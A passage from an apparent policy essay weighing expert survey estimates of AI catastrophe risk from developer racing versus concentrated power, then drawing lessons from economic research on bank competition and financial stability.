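| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |

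The difference between the two numbers in the table is far too small to show that concentration is even slightly more dangerous than racing, and the numbers came from different groups of people. The intervals show roughly how much each average might have changed with another sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

A bigger problem is that the study didn't ask what would happen if the number of developers changed. Both risks can be high at once, as they would be if three very powerful companies were racing one another. They also overlap with the third risk in the table, because a company in a hurry is more likely to release a model that helps somebody build a weapon. One panellist raised their ratings after deciding that many severe harms could be traced to competition. It therefore makes no sense to add or subtract the percentages, and Saeri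 and colleagues didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe from any cause.

Expert estimates are also hard to interpret because the definition of a catastrophe covers very different harms, including a million deaths, permanent authoritarian rule and large financial losses. One panellist calculated that the financial threshold would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, even in a future that went well for most people. An expert who gave an 18% chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power could therefore have been thinking of financial loss, dictatorship or both.

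The effect of mitigation is more informative. Racing starts with a slightly lower chance of catastrophe than concentrated power, but pragmatic measures cut it by about ten percentage points, compared with only seven for concentrated power. Because racing started lower, its bigger drop can't be explained by the effect Saeri and colleagues warn about, that larger risks may fall further simply because they have more room to fall. The experts' comments suggest a reason. One thought that a little coordination could ease the race, perhaps through an insurer the developers jointly own, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. Another called the concentration of power self-reinforcing, because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it.

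If the panel is right, that supports using rules to tackle the race but not relying on them to disperse power. But the survey didn't define the pragmatic measures, so each expert had to imagine a set of policies, and few of them probably imagined merging every American developer into one.

Specialists may also overrate the danger they study. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included the concentration of power, making it the second most common choice after cyberattacks and weapons. Competitive dynamics wasn't in the top five, although the experts who rated it had put it level with the most severe risks. The two questions measured different things, so the difference is only weak evidence that specialists overrate their own subject.

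The experts were also not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record did. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of the main tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so the low figures don't refute the panel. Only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier AI company, so hardly anyone on the panel had recently experienced race pressure from the inside. The last round also ended five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

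The study is good evidence that people who have thought hard about AI risk regard neither racing nor concentrated power as a minor concern, but it gives no reason to prefer three developers to one, or eight to three.

### What bank competition can teach

Economists have argued about a similar trade-off in banking, where they have far better data. In theory, competition could make banks more reckless, because a less profitable bank has less to lose if a gamble fails. It could also make them safer, because borrowers can repay cheaper loans more easily.

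The evidence as a whole supports neither theory. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability. *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) recoded those studies and added 762 estimates from 35 others. It put every result on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number means that more competition goes with more stability. The average of all 1,360 estimates was between −0.009 and −0.001, depending on the weighting, which is much closer to zero than the 0.07 the paper used as its benchmark for a "small" effect.

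The net effect is hard to judge partly because researchers defined competition and stability differently. Some measured competition by the market share of the three or five largest banks, and others by how far a bank could raise its prices above its costs. For stability, they used bank failures, bad loans, swings in profit and several other measures. Havránek and Žigraiová found that these choices systematically affected the results. Frontier AI would pose the same problem. An industry in which only three companies have held the lead looks concentrated, but if they overtake each other every couple of months, it also looks fiercely competitive.

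An average near zero can also hide real effects that point in opposite directions. The clearest evidence of an effect comes from American banking law in the late nineteenth century. Opening a national bank required twice as much capital in a town with more than 6,000 inhabitants, as counted by the census, as in a smaller one. A town of 6,100 was much like a town of 5,900 except that new banks found it harder to enter. The rule affected only new banks, so any change in how existing banks behaved must have come from the threat of competition, not from a change in their own regulation.

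In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) use more than 110,000 bank balance sheets to compare towns where it became harder to open a bank after the 1880 census with towns where it was easier. Lending grew by about 20 percentage points less over the next ten years in the towns where it became harder, according to Liberty Street Economics. The local economy grew faster where opening a bank was easier, but banks there took more risks and were more likely to fail in hard times. The economists conclude that competition can cause both growth and instability.

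This is about as clear an answer as economic history can provide, but we still can't tell from it whether easier entry was worth it. A farmer who got a loan and a depositor who lost his savings would probably have disagreed. Similarly, better data on AI could show the effects of adding a developer without settling how many there should be.

The comparison with banking fails in several ways, most of which make AI harder to judge. Each national bank could have only one branch, so thousands of towns formed separate markets that economists could compare. A law that applied only to AI models above a certain size would be harder to study than the 6,000-inhabitant rule, because it would cover only a handful of developers, all selling to the same customers as the exempt ones. Banks also fail often enough for researchers to count the failures.

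Some AI developers and politicians expect that whoever pulls ahead now will more or less win the whole industry for good. Banks don't expect this from a year of fast growth, so the banking results may understate how much risk an AI developer would take to get ahead.

The biggest difference is who bears the loss. A bank's owners lose their investment when it fails, which gives them some reason to be careful, and since the nineteenth century the United States has added deposit insurance and a central bank to protect others. When a developer loses control of a dangerous model, most of the victims may be people who never used it. No government has anything like deposit insurance for them, and if the weights have been copied, nobody can shut the model down the way a regulator closes a failed bank.
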